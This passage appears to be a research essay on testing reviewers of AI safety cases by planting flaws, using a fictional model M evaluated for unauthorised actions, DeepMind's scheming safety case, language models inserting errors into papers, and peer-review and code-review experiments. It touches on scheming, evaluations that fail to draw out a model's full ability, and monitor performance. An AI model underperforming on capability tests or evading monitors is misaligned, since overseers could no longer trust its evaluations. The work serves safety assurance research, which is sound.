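- DeepMind claims that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. In July 2024, however, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers.

The CrowdStrike outage refutes DeepMind's claim as worded, but how serious that is depends on interpretation. The outage was an accident, while DeepMind's supporting discussion is about employees who sabotage or take over the company, so a more charitable reader might call this loose wording. The reviewers also applied the standard appropriate to a deployment decision, although they couldn't tell whether DeepMind had used the case for one or meant it as research. A different panel might well have produced a shorter list. Even so, the gap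 between the top claim and the argument is hard to dispute, and it is enough to rule out the published version as a sound starting argument.

### Four sources of starting arguments

An experimenter can write a small argument, repair a published one, choose a subject where the claim can be checked independently, or use a historical case whose flaw an accident exposed. The ratings below are rough judgements.

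| Source | Realism | Cost | Certainty about soundness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small argument written for the test | Low | Low | High |
| Published case that experts have repaired | High, if the repairs are modest | High | Moderate |
| Argument with an independently checkable claim | Varies, often low | Moderate | High for the claim, lower for the reasoning |
| Historical case with a flaw exposed by an accident | High | Moderate to high | High for that flaw, low for everything else |

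The case for M is a small argument of this kind. Because M is fictional, the experimenter can stipulate that the testing log is accurate and that the table covers all of the engineers' work. That leaves only the reasoning to check, and with three subclaims a few experts could do that in an afternoon. They would need to fix the unsupported assumption about the 10% threshold. The drawback is that a detection rate measured on a two-page argument is probably too optimistic for a two-hundred-page case, though the two NASA runs don't settle this because too much changed between them.

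Repairing a published case takes far more work. The DeepMind review took about four person-months for one round of criticism, without any repairs. Some of the repairs it suggests need only editing, such as narrowing the top claim to harm through scheming. Others need new evidence, such as data on how well human reviewers and automated monitors perform in realistic conditions, or tests of the model with the tools and memory it would have in use. An outside experimenter can't produce that evidence, and inventing it would make the case partly fictional. Weakening the top claim until the existing evidence supports it could leave a claim too modest to base a decision on. Expert reviewers may also miss flaws. The DeepMind reviewers did not have time to develop a few significant doubts from their first reading.

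An independent check shows only whether an argument's claim is true, not whether its reasoning is sound. Suppose an argument claims to prove that a short program never returns a negative number. If the program accepts only a thousand possible inputs, the experimenter can run them all. A negative output would show that the argument is flawed, but if none turns up, the reasoning could still be bad. The check is even less informative for inductive arguments, because an argument that supports its claim with 95% confidence can be sound even when the claim is false. To be sure of the reasoning, the experimenter needs a subject where every step can be checked, as in a formal proof. But such an argument leaves out most of the judgement about evidence that makes safety cases difficult to review.

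Accidents can reveal flaws that are realistic because nobody planted them. Greenwell and colleagues began studying such flaws after analysing failures such as that of a minimum safe altitude warning system, which contributed to a major airline accident. They hold that if a failure was systemic, the safety case was flawed and should be repaired. The original and repaired versions could then serve as the flawed and unflawed copies. The experimenter first has to establish that the argument was at fault, since an event can happen even if the safety case was correct that it was very unlikely.

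Historical cases have other problems. Reviewers may recognise a famous accident and know where to look. The rest of the argument may also contain flaws that the accident did not reveal. And if the case was reviewed before the accident, those reviewers missed its flaw, so it is probably harder to find than most. The hand-planted faults that Andrews and colleagues studied had a similar bias, because the original experimenters had discarded the easy ones.

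A sensible plan would use small arguments to measure false rejections, where certainty about soundness matters most, and add some repaired real cases to check whether detection rates hold up in long documents. It should include many starting arguments of each kind, since one odd case can otherwise determine the result. *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect* (2026) tested whether AI code reviewers catch more planted defects when they look twice. The entire gain in the paired comparison came from a single case and was not statistically significant. The researchers concluded that they needed more cases to say how much a second look helps.

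### Why matched pairs tolerate some native flaws

None of these sources guarantees an argument without native flaws, but this matters less with a matched pair because both copies contain the same ones. Suppose M's testing log has a confusing paragraph that nobody noticed before the test. Some reviewers will mark the case down for it, but they should do so about equally often with either copy. Only one copy contains the ten-minute limit. If the experimenter assigns reviewers to copies at random and acceptance is lower for the copy with the limit, the confusing paragraph can't explain the difference.

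The pair also lets an experimenter start from a native flaw. DeepMind's top claim is broader than its argument supports, so the published case could be the flawed copy, and a version with a narrower top claim could be the other. Reviewers would then be looking for a mistake that real authors made. Comparing the copies could show whether reviewers notice the overbroad claim and whether it affects their decision. It could not provide a false rejection rate, because the other 19 defeaters would stay in both copies and neither would be sound.

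Some native flaws are a problem even when the experimenter wants only the difference in acceptance between the two copies. In the hypothetical test, 80% of reviewers accepted the unflawed copy and 47% accepted the flawed one, a gap of 33 percentage points. Suppose both copies also had a native flaw so conspicuous that half of the reviewers who would have accepted each copy rejected it instead. Acceptance would fall to 40% and 23%, and the gap would shrink to 17 points. The reviewers would be just as good at spotting the time limit as before, but its effect on their decisions would look half as large, and the experimenter would need more reviewers to distinguish it from chance.

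A native flaw can also make the seeded one irrelevant. If M's testers had evaluated the wrong model, it would hardly matter how long each attempt lasted, and a reviewer who noticed the error might reasonably stop there. So the experimenter still has to check for fatal native flaws before the test, especially in the part of the argument where the seeded flaw will go.

### When a reviewer finds a real native flaw

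Reviewers will report problems that the experimenter didn't plant, and some of those problems will be real. Before reporting each issue, Graydon and Kelly checked whether it reflected a defect in the standard itself or only a mistake they had made in writing out its argument, a step they call issue sentencing. They discarded 52 of the 173 issues as their own mistakes. An experimenter can check unexpected objections in a similar way. The people who judge the objections should not know which copy the reviewer read or whether the reviewer accepted it.

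If the reviewer's objection is mistaken, it counts as a false alarm. If it is correct but minor, the experimenter adds it to a list of native flaws for both copies. The reviewer deserves no penalty for reporting it, but rejecting the copy without the seeded flaw because of it still counts as a false rejection, since the top claim holds.

A fatal native flaw makes the supposedly sound copy unsound. Everyone who rejected it was right to, even if their reasons were bad, so the experimenter has to leave that copy out of the false rejection rate. The detection rate for the seeded flaw may still be usable if the native flaw didn't distract reviewers from it or make it irrelevant. To use the pair again, the experimenter should make the same repair in both copies and find new reviewers, because the old ones already know the argument.

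The experimenter should write these rules down before seeing any results. Otherwise, whenever reviewers did badly on a starting argument, the experimenter would be tempted to examine it more closely, find a flaw, and drop the pair. The report should list the native flaws found and any pairs dropped because of them. If a flawed starting argument came from the safety case of a system still in use, the experimenter should also tell the people responsible for that system about the flaw.

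## Choosing, planting and checking the flaws

Once the starting argument is ready, the experimenter has to choose which flaws to plant in it. One possible flaw is the ten-minute limit in M's testing log, but reviewers who catch it might still miss a confused definition or an ignored result. Researchers have published several lists of flaws to choose from.

### Lists of possible flaws

Greenwell and colleagues built their list of fallacies from five general catalogues of bad arguments, which had between 32 and 107 entries each. They assumed that safety cases contain no emotional appeals or deliberate deception, so they left those out. They also dropped mistakes in strict deduction and most mistakes about cause and effect as unlikely. After merging near-duplicates they had 33 fallacies in eight groups:

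- circular reasoning, which assumes its own conclusion;
- diversionary arguments, which surround a weak claim with irrelevant material;
- fallacious appeals, for example to common practice or to someone who is no authority on the subject;
- mathematical fallacies, such as relying on too small a sample;
- unsupported assertions;
- anecdotal arguments, which show that a claim holds in some circumstances but not in general;
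- omission of key evidence;
- linguistic fallacies, such as using one word in two senses.

The list omits some mistakes that the researchers had identified. They found four hasty generalisations in the aircraft separation case but dropped that fallacy because its definition was broad enough to cover most of the others. The assumption about deception is also a poor fit for a developer with something to hide, so an experimenter worried about that would have to add deception back to the list.

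*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* covers more than faulty reasoning. It sorts defeaters from six safety arguments into seven categories: logical fallacies, problems in the operating context, invalid evidence, poor requirements, structural weaknesses such as a missing backup, deliberate attacks, and uncertainty. Most of its examples concern small drones. For instance, one argument relies on a maximum safe wind speed, and the defeater is that the tests behind that figure did not include turbulent wind.

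Many of these defeaters are facts that might be true of a system, such as a loose battery, rather than mistakes in a document. To plant one, the experimenter picks a doubt that a competent safety case would answer, keeps the answer in one copy of the case and removes it from the other. The experimenter can't do this with the "unknown unknowns" that the taxonomy includes under uncertainty, because the experimenter hasn't thought of them.

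Both lists concern physical systems such as aircraft and drones. The outside reviewers' objections to DeepMind's scheming case are closer to what M's reviewers would face. One objection, that nine tests of situational awareness all depended on the same ability, would be easy to adapt into a planted flaw.

The experimenter also needs a precise record of each flaw. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) propose a form that records which part of a safety case a defeater affects, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how to deal with it. They designed the form for real safety cases and have not yet studied how people use it, but it would also work as an answer key for a test. They complain that several published defeaters amount to "Unless it doesn't work". If the answer key were that vague, nobody could decide whether a reviewer who wrote "the testing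 looks weak" had found the flaw.

Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", which means selecting or omitting defeaters to make a safety case look robust. A company could manipulate a seeded-flaw test in a similar way, by planting flaws that are easy to find so that its reviewers score well.

### Flaws in form and flaws in meaning

Graydon, in *Formal Assurance Arguments*, asks which of these mistakes a computer could catch. A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form, so it remains when meaningless letters replace the terms. Suppose M's safety case contained this argument: if M is safe, it will score below 10%; M scored below 10%; therefore M is safe. In letters, this is "if A then B; B; therefore A", which logicians call affirming the consequent. Someone who has studied logic can spot it without knowing anything about AI.

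An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean. In Graydon's example, the fictional Desert Bank is a bank, and banks are next to rivers, so the Desert Bank is next to a river. He wrote this argument in Prolog, a programming language for logic. It passes the computer's check because its form is valid, but a person sees at once that "bank" has two meanings.

Sometimes even the meaning of the words is not enough to tell whether an argument is flawed. Arguing from ignorance means treating a lack of evidence against a claim as proof of the claim. But as Graydon points out, a householder who looks inside her garage and sees no car is right to conclude that there is no car. How far we should trust such an argument depends on how thorough the search was. The case for M has the same structure, which is why the testing log is so important.

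Graydon then went back to the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three safety cases. They were of seven types:

| Type of fallacy | Number found |
|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 |
| Ambiguous or misleading language | 10 |
| Omission of key evidence | 5 |
| Red herring | 5 |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 |
| Composition (inferring that the whole is safe because the parts are) | 2 |

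None of the seven types is strictly formal. A proof checker cannot determine how the parts of a real system interact, for example, or which evidence is essential. Three safety cases are a small sample, and since 15 of the 16 "wrong reasons" were one repeated inference, the counts are a poor guide to how many flaws of each type to plant. But there is little evidence that formal mistakes are a real problem. Graydon surveyed 20 papers that proposed making such arguments formal, and only one offered any, citing these same fallacies.

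A test built on formal slips would therefore measure the wrong skill. People trained in logic would do best, even if they couldn't evaluate an AI model, and a company could find such slips with software anyway. A few may still be worth planting and reporting separately, since Graydon notes that nobody knows how well human reviewers spot them.

Yuan, Manandhar and colleagues are more hopeful about software. In *Automatically Detecting Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, they propose translating claims into a logical language so that a program can look for missing premises. If an argument infers that a system is safe because each part is safe, the program flags it unless it includes a premise that the parts do not interact. This could catch an author who forgot about interactions, but not one who wrongly denied them. If reviewers will have such a tool, the experimenter should plant a false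 or unsupported premise about interactions instead of deleting the premise.

### Six ways to break the case for M

The lists name kinds of mistake, but an experimenter needs specific edits to a document. Here are six for the case for M, each made in a separate copy.

| Edit | The flawed copy | What a competent reviewer would need in order to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the evidence that the testers drew out M's full ability | In place of the testing log is one sentence stating that experienced testers ran the evaluation. | Knowledge that weak testing can produce a low score, and of what strong testing involves |
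| Cite results from an earlier version of M | The results and the log are for version 1. The engineers will get version 2, which had further training. | Both version numbers, and the knowledge that further training can add abilities |
| Shift the meaning of "task success" | In the table of tasks, M succeeds if it takes the unauthorised action. In the results sheet, it must also finish the coding job. | Both definitions, and the realisation that stealing a password does harm even if the job then fails |
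| Generalise from 12 tasks | The testers ran 12 of the 200 tasks, and M succeeded at none. | The number of tasks, the confidence that the case claims, and some statistics |
| Ignore a contrary result | An appendix reports a second run, in which M succeeded at 31 of the 200 tasks, or 15.5%. The argument uses only the first. | Time to read the appendix, and a check that the case gives no good reason to disregard the second run |
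| Combine safe parts without considering how they interact | The testers gave M a file editor for some tasks and a terminal for others, but never both. The engineers' version has both. | A list of the tools M will have in use, and enough knowledge of computing to see that M could write a script with one tool and run it with the other |

Planning these edits shows that the starting argument lacks M's version number, a list of the tools M will have when deployed, and an exact definition of success. The experimenter has to add these details to the unflawed copy too, or its reviewers could fairly object that they are missing.

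The edits also test different abilities. A careful reader with little technical background could catch the shifted definition or the ignored result. Catching the missing log, the old version or the separate tools requires knowledge of AI or computing, and catching the problem with the 12 tasks requires statistics. An average over all six edits would hide a reviewer's weakness in one of these areas, so the experimenter should report the results for each edit separately.

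Deletions can be obvious or subtle. If the experimenter removes only the testing log, the GSN diagram has a claim with no evidence under it, and anyone who knows the notation can see the gap. If the experimenter removes the claim as well, the diagram looks complete, and reviewers have to think of the missing claim themselves. Jackson's *Fallacies and heuristics* gives a reason to expect that to be much harder. Drawing on research into conversation, she argues that people accept most of what others tell them and examine the grounds for a claim only when something seems wrong. Reviewers should be more suspicious than people in conversation, but removing both the claim and its evidence leaves nothing in the diagram to make them suspicious.

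Relying on the old test results is a faulty analogy, which assumes that two things alike in some ways are alike in another that matters. Yuan and colleagues suggest that an analogy of this kind may have led to the loss of an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. The old results might be acceptable if M's safety team showed that the differences between versions 1 and 2 were minor, so the flawed copy must not contain any such argument.

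The shifted definition repeats the Desert Bank mistake. Suppose M took the unauthorised action in 46 of the 200 tasks but finished the coding job in only 6 of those. Its success rate is 23% under the definition in the table of tasks, well over the danger threshold, but the results sheet still gives 3%.

An experimenter can calculate how few tasks would make the argument unsound, which was not possible for the number of attempts per task. Suppose the case claims 95% confidence that M would succeed at fewer than 10% of tasks like these, and treat the 12 tasks that the testers ran as a random sample. If M's true success rate were exactly 10%, it would still fail all 12 with probability 0.9^12, or 28%, so 12 failures are far too little evidence for the claim. The probability of failing every task is 5.2% for 28 tasks and 4.7% for 29, so the testers would need at least 29 tasks without a success.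 The experimenter could plant 12 tasks in one copy and 20 in another, knowing that both are too few. Planting 28 would be a mistake, because no sensible reviewer would treat 28 tasks differently from 29.

The documents that reviewers receive have to include the contrary result. DeepMind's outside reviewers could cite the CrowdStrike outage because it had been in the news, but M is fictional, so reviewers can know only what the experimenter tells them about it.

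The record for the outdated results might look like this, with the first five entries adapted from the form that Gohar and colleagues propose:

- *Part affected:* the claim that M scored below the danger threshold, and the results sheet beneath it.
- *Description:* the results are for version 1, but the engineers will use version 2.
- *Rationale:* further training may have raised M's score above the threshold, and nothing in the case rules this out.
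- *Assumption:* the further training was substantial, as the case's description of version 2 indicates.
- *Severity:* fatal.
- *Where a reviewer can find it:* the version numbers in the results sheet and in the description of the planned use.

### Checking a flaw before use

In the hypothetical test, 5 of the 18 reviewers who noticed the ten-minute limit accepted the case anyway because they thought the limit was minor. The experimenter can call that a mistake only if other people have confirmed that the limit is fatal. The person who planted it is a poor judge of that because they chose it for seeming serious.

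Two or three experts who don't know what was planted should first read the flawed copy as a reviewer would, but without a deadline. The experimenter then shows them the original and flawed copies with the differences marked, and asks whether the top claim still holds at the stated confidence. The experts should answer before they see the experimenter's explanation. For this check only, the marked differences should include some harmless ones, such as 48 attempts per task instead of 50, so that the experts can't assume every change is a flaw. If they disagree about whether a flaw is fatal, the experimenter should rewrite it or leave it out of the main results.

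The experts' first reading also helps show whether reviewers can find the flaw at all. If no expert finds it, the experimenter should list the passages a reader would have to compare and the outside knowledge they would need. If finding the flaw depends on a version number that appears only in the company's private files, reviewers cannot find it and have done nothing wrong by missing it.

Other signs can reveal a flaw to a reviewer who doesn't understand it. After a deletion, the section numbers may jump from 4.2 to 4.4, or a sentence may refer to an appendix that no longer exists. An added sentence may differ in style from the text around it. By Jackson's account, people look harder at a claim once something seems wrong, so these oddities could raise the detection rate even among reviewers who don't suspect tampering. The experimenter should renumber the sections, rewrite the relevant passage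 in both copies, and keep the two about the same length.

To check whether a planted flaw has a giveaway, the experimenter can show pairs of copies to people who know nothing about AI and ask which copy in each pair contains the flaw. If there is none, they should be right about half the time. Someone who guesses on 20 pairs will get 15 or more right only about 2% of the time, so a score that high suggests a giveaway. The test works less well for flaws like the shifted definition, which a layperson could spot by reading carefully.

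### Grading difficulty with a pilot

Experimenters are unlikely to judge well how hard a flaw is to find, because they already know where it is. A better method is to run a pilot in which people similar to the eventual reviewers read the flawed copies and report what they find. These people can't take part in the main test.

A small pilot can grade a flaw's difficulty only roughly. If 3 of 10 readers find a flaw, the 95% confidence interval for its true detection rate runs from about 7% to 65%. A pilot of this size can separate flaws that nearly everyone finds from flaws that hardly anyone finds, but it can't rank the ones in between. If nobody finds a flaw, the experimenter should check again that it can be found.

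The overall detection rate depends largely on the mix of easy and hard flaws. Reviewers who find 80% of the easy flaws and 20% of the hard ones will find 50% overall if half of the flaws are easy, and 65% if three-quarters are. The experimenter should fix the mix before the main test and report the detection rate for each grade of difficulty. Keeping only the hard flaws would repeat the problem with the hand-planted faults that Andrews and colleagues studied.

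### Letting language models insert the errors

Planting and checking flaws by hand is slow. Xi, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *FLAWS*, automated most of the work for scientific papers, in order to test how well language models find errors. They started with 623 papers accepted at ICML 2025, a machine-learning conference, and used two models separately, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT 5. Each model went through the same steps:

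1. It listed the paper's main falsifiable claims.
2. For each claim, it rewrote one or more passages to introduce an error that undermines the claim, and explained the error. The prompt asked for a realistic conceptual mistake that a reader could identify from the text alone.
3. A fresh instance of the same model removed invalid errors, such as those that the new text openly admitted or that only pointed out an existing weakness of the paper.
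4. A fresh instance also removed errors that seemed too easy, meaning that it expected a language model to find them more than about 20% of the time.
5. Another instance searched the altered paper for the error. If it succeeded, Xi and colleagues discarded the error.

Gemini produced 4,025 errors, of which 39% remained after these steps. GPT 5 produced 9,154, of which 7% remained. Some of the altered papers then failed to compile into PDFs. Xi and colleagues kept one error per remaining paper in each model's set, which left 713 paper-error pairs.

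If the experimenter starts from the paper's claims rather than a list of fallacies, every error targets something the paper depends on, and the errors aren't limited to mistakes already catalogued. This approach would be easier with a safety case than with a paper, because a safety case states its claims explicitly.

The weak point is that some of the inserted errors may not be real errors. Xi and colleagues had machine-learning researchers check 58 of them, two researchers to each, and the researchers accepted 57. The other could not be identified from the paper alone. That is a good result, but one in 58 is compatible with a true rate of invalid errors as high as 9%. The researchers also knew that the errors had been inserted, which is an easier standard to meet than having experts read the paper without being told about them.

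One published example shows how debatable a planted error can be. The original paper claims that reviewers who collude by bidding on one another's papers can get assigned to as many as 30% of them without detection. In the paper's formula, a bid doubles the score that matches a reviewer to a paper. Gemini changed the formula so that a bid adds only 0.1, and explained that this is often too little for the collusion to work. That is plausible, but the explanation includes no rerun of the paper's simulation with the altered formula, so an expert could reasonably doubt that the error is fatal.

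Discarding every error the model finds could also increase the share of bad items, because the errors that survive may be harmless or impossible to find, with no real mistake present, rather than subtle. The filter for invalid errors should prevent this, but it removed fewer than 1% of the errors and used the same model to check its own work.

Filtering also makes the surviving errors unrepresentative, because it selects for hard ones. The best model in the study located 39% of them when allowed ten guesses, and that rate can't be applied to errors in general. GPT 5's errors were harder to find than Gemini's, but Xi and colleagues cannot tell whether GPT 5 wrote subtler errors or Gemini removed fewer of the easy ones. If the reviewers are also AI models, one of them may share the blind spots of the model that planted the errors. When ranking the models, Xi and colleagues left out results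 where the same model had inserted the error and searched for it.

For safety cases, a language model would be most useful for drafting many candidate flaws. It should also reword the same passage in the unflawed copy, without adding a flaw, so that its style appears in both copies. Human experts should still decide which flaws are fatal and possible to find, and the pilot should measure how hard they are to find.

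## Testing human reviewers, with and without warning

An experimenter with a checked argument and a set of graded flaws can start recruiting reviewers, and must decide how much to tell them. In an announced test, reviewers know they are taking part in a study, though not necessarily what it is about. In an unannounced test, they receive the flawed document as part of their normal work and believe it is real. Announced tests are better for comparing methods and counting the flaws people find. Unannounced tests show what an organisation approves in practice, but they involve deceiving people at work.

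### Planned trials on safety arguments

In 2006 Greenwell and colleagues planned to test their list of fallacies on students and professional engineers. Participants would read a set of safety arguments and mark those they judged fallacious, and the experimenters would compare people who had the list with people who did not. This design scores verdicts on whole arguments, so someone who marked a fallacious argument for the wrong reason would still be scored as correct.

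Graydon later suggested counting the formal fallacies that people miss when they review an argument by hand. He also wanted to time two groups, one looking only for informal fallacies and the other for both kinds, to find out how much work a proof checker would save. He wrote that even data from one or two systems would be better than none. His evidence that reviewers overlook fallacies was the disagreement between Greenwell's two reviewers. Neither paper reports a completed trial, so for now the numbers have to come from people reviewing other kinds of document.

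### Errors planted in medical papers

Medical journals have run large tests of this kind. Research papers and safety cases both use evidence to support a conclusion, and reviewers recommend accepting or rejecting them.

Annals of Emergency Medicine published one such test in 1998. In it, 199 people reviewed a report of a fictitious migraine drug trial that contained 10 major and 13 minor errors. On average they found about a third of the major errors. The 117 who recommended rejection found 39% of them, the 67 who asked for revisions found 30%, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. So recommendations depended partly on what reviewers found. But 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the conclusions, a flaw that would be fatal in a safety case.

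The same year, researchers at the BMJ, a general medical journal, added eight weaknesses to a paper the journal had already accepted and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two weaknesses on average. About one in six mentioned none, and one in ten mentioned four or more.

The BMJ then ran a longer experiment with 607 reviewers. Each was to review three papers, several months apart, with nine major and five minor errors in each paper. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article about peer review and predatory publishers, reports that 418 to 522 of them reviewed each paper. On average, they found between 2.58 and 3.0 of the nine major errors, or roughly 30%. The error they found most often was a biased way of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper had spotted it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject the paper.

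The study mainly aimed to test reviewer training. Some reviewers attended a workshop, others worked through a training package alone, and a control group got no training. On the second paper, reviewers in the two trained groups found an average of 3.14 and 2.96 major errors, compared with 2.13 in the control group. This advantage was gone six months later.

A meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, pooled the BMJ's trial with three others that tested training, mentoring or feedback. It found no effect on the quality of reviewers' reports. The trials differed a good deal and the confidence interval was wide, so a modest benefit remains possible. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* suggests that longer programmes may help, and proposes calibrating reviewers on test manuscripts to measure how accurately they identify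 problems.

Training also made the BMJ's reviewers harsher. On the second paper, 92% and 84% of reviewers in the two trained groups recommended rejection, compared with 76% of the control group. Rejection was correct because every copy was badly flawed. But nobody reviewed a sound copy, so the false rejection rate is unknown, and some of the increase may come from a greater readiness to reject any paper.

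The control group found only 24% of the major errors, yet 76% of its members rejected the paper, probably because it contained nine such errors. Suppose a reviewer has a 24% chance of noticing each error, independently of the others, and rejects the paper on noticing any of them. The chance of missing all nine is 0.76^9, or about 8%. If the paper had only one major error, the same reviewer would miss it 76% of the time. A real safety case may well have only one fatal flaw, so planting several in one copy will make reviewers' decisions look more reliable than they are.

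*Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study of native errors in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a set of randomised trials. That is lower than the BMJ's 30%, but the two figures come from different papers and reviewers, and deficient reporting is a different kind of fault from a bad method.

### One paper with a strong or a weak result

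None of these journals compared a flawed paper with a sound copy. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues came closer in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*. They wrote a fake paper whose main result appeared in an animated graph, and had 108 computer-science researchers, most of them PhD students, review it. Half of the reviewers saw the animation, in which the paper's method improved a rating by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. The other half saw only a frozen first frame, in which the improvement was 0.02 points.

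The weak result lowered the average score for how well the evidence supported the conclusions from 2.35 to 1.91 out of 4. The overall score fell only from 6.04 to 5.52 out of 10, even though the paper's main result had almost disappeared, and that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.058). This is a good reason to record reviewers' decisions as well as their opinion of the evidence. The comparison is limited because the frozen graph showed the weak evidence openly, which makes it easier to notice than a hidden error, and because each session lasted only half an hour.

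Liu and colleagues then told the second group that a technical fault had frozen the graph, showed them the animation, and let them change their scores. The revised scores averaged 5.91 and 2.39, close to the averages for people who had seen the animation from the start. The researchers had expected first impressions to keep the revised scores lower, but found no significant evidence of this.

This second stage resembles the review of a real safety case, where authors answer objections and repair the document. An experimenter could reproduce it by showing the unflawed version to reviewers who rejected the flawed one and seeing whether they change their minds. Safety case reviewers might be less forgiving, though. Liu and colleagues blamed a technical fault so that reviewers would not penalise the authors for a mistake, but a reviewer who has just found a ten-minute limit in M's testing log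 has reason to distrust the rest.

The experiment also shows how to hide the purpose of an announced test. The researchers told participants they were studying the effect of animations on reviews, which explained the unusual graph. Afterwards they asked whether anyone had suspected deception. They planned to exclude anyone who had guessed the real purpose, but nobody had.

### Telling reviewers what to look for

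The number of flaws reviewers find can depend heavily on whether they know what kind to look for. Good evidence comes from code review, in which developers read a colleague's proposed change before it goes into a program.

Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, in *Why Don’t Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, asked 146 people, most of them working developers, to review a change to software for managing employees' holidays. The researchers said only that they wanted to improve code review. Each copy contained one of two security flaws. One was SQL injection, a standard textbook example, in which the program pasted whatever the user typed into a database command, so an attacker could add commands of their own. The other let employees who were buying extra days of holiday enter a negative number and get money back.

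After the first review, the experimenters warned participants that the code had a vulnerability, without saying what or where it was. Those who had missed it could look again.

| | SQL injection | Negative days |
|---|---|---|
| Number of reviewers | 80 | 66 |
| Found the flaw without a warning | 52 (65%) | 14 (21%) |
| Found it after the warning | 13 (16%) | 7 (11%) |
| Never found it | 15 (19%) | 45 (68%) |

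Braz and colleagues report that reviewers were at first seven times more likely to find the SQL injection than the other flaw. That figure is an odds ratio, and the share of reviewers who found the SQL injection was about three times as high. This is still a large difference, since both flaws have the same cause and are simple to fix.

After the warning, 20 of the 80 people who had missed their flaw found it. Several explained that they had been checking whether the code worked and had not thought about security. No comparison group took a second look without a warning, so some of the 20 may have found the flaw just because they reread the code.

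A warning can also lead people to mistake another error for the flaw they were warned about. The experimenters had planted an ordinary bug in every copy, partly to check that participants were making an effort. Eight explanations for missing the negative-days flaw were that the participant had mistaken this bug for the vulnerability. Someone warned before reviewing M's case could find a harmless slip, assume it was the planted flaw, and stop. The experimenter should tell warned reviewers to keep looking after they find a first error.

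It is realistic to ask reviewers to look for a certain type of problem, but not to tell them that a real document definitely contains a flaw. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) tested the realistic kind of instruction with 150 people, randomly assigned to four groups. Participants reviewed code that registered users of a website and had two flaws. It could write private data into an error log, and it protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break quickly.

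| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the log flaw | Found the MD5 flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mention of security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security problems | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a 22-item checklist | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with a 7-item checklist fitted to the code | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

A short instruction roughly tripled the share of reviewers who found the MD5 flaw, and raised the share who found the log flaw from almost none to nearly half. Adding a checklist to the instruction made no significant difference, even when the checklist was short and every item applied to the code. Porter and Votta also found no benefit from checklists. Most people who opened the study did not finish it, so the four groups may have lost different kinds of people, but that is unlikely to explain such a large effect from the instruction.

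Some reviewers in the first group assumed security was someone else's job. One wrote, "I would assume there would be some separate security assessment." The same could happen with M's safety case if an AI specialist expects a statistician to check the sample size and the statistician expects the AI specialist to check the testing log.

The main detection rate in a seeded-flaw test should come from reviewers who have only their usual instructions. If a company never tells its reviewers to check whether testers drew out a model's full ability, the experimenter should not tell them either. After reviewers decide, the experimenter can warn them and offer a second look, scoring the two rounds separately. Reviewers who find the flaw only after a warning probably had the necessary knowledge but were not applying it. Those who still miss it, like 45 of the 52 reviewers who took a second look for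 the negative-days flaw, may need different training, or the company may need different reviewers.

### Expertise and time

Before their main experiment, Braz and colleagues gave the website code to two security engineers, and each found both flaws before reading the checklist. Two people is a very small sample, but the result suggests that specialists would have done much better than the average participant.

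Seniority seems to matter less than relevant practice. In the holiday experiment, people did better if they reviewed code often and thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own. Years of professional experience made no significant difference. According to *Problems with Peer Review*, editors tend to rate a reviewer's work higher if the reviewer has a background in statistical or epidemiological analysis. In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, junior researchers with training and a structured online tool identified badly reported trials more accurately than journals' usual process. That study combined the training with the tool, so it does not show which helped.

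An experimenter should therefore recruit people who have the knowledge needed to detect the flaws, and record how often each person does this kind of review. These results are also a reason to test senior decision-makers directly, including the executives who would read safety cases under OpenAI's training guidelines.

The effect of time is less clear, because none of these experiments assigned it at random. In the website experiment, people who spent longer were more likely to find the log flaw, but not significantly more likely to find the MD5 flaw. That may be because more time helps, or because careful people take longer. The BMJ's reviewers spent about two hours on a paper, and those with training took no longer than the others. Randomly assigning reviewers two hours or two days with M's case could settle the question for safety cases.

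### When flaws are rare

Every paper in the BMJ's tests and every piece of code in the two security experiments had a serious flaw. In real work, reviewers may read many acceptable documents for each bad one, and research on visual search suggests that this makes them more likely to miss a flaw.

In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked people to look for tools among other objects on a screen, a task similar to searching bags at an airport. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar effect among radiologists. They added a set of mammograms to a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the set. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12%. This happens partly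 because people become less willing to report something that is rarely there, so they also raise fewer false alarms.

Reading a safety case takes hours or days rather than seconds, and reviewers have to give reasons, so these percentages may not apply. But a reviewer who has approved forty safety cases in a row probably expects to approve the next one, which could lower both the detection rate and the false rejection rate.

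An experimenter can't reproduce a rate of one flawed argument in a hundred, because testing one flaw would take a hundred reviews. A more practical design gives each reviewer several short arguments, most of them sound, without revealing the proportion. The experimenter should report how many were flawed. If half were, the measured detection rate is probably higher than it would be in an organisation that seldom sees a bad case.

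### Whose name is on the argument

People may also judge the same reasoning differently depending on who they think wrote it. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 American adults to rate the logical accuracy of comments on news stories. Each person rated 32 comments, half of which contained a fallacy such as a false dilemma or a slippery slope. One group saw the comments without a label. The others saw them labelled as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance. Humans had actually written all of them with AI assistance.

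The labels affected ratings of the bad arguments only:

| Label | Average rating of fallacious comments (out of 5) |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
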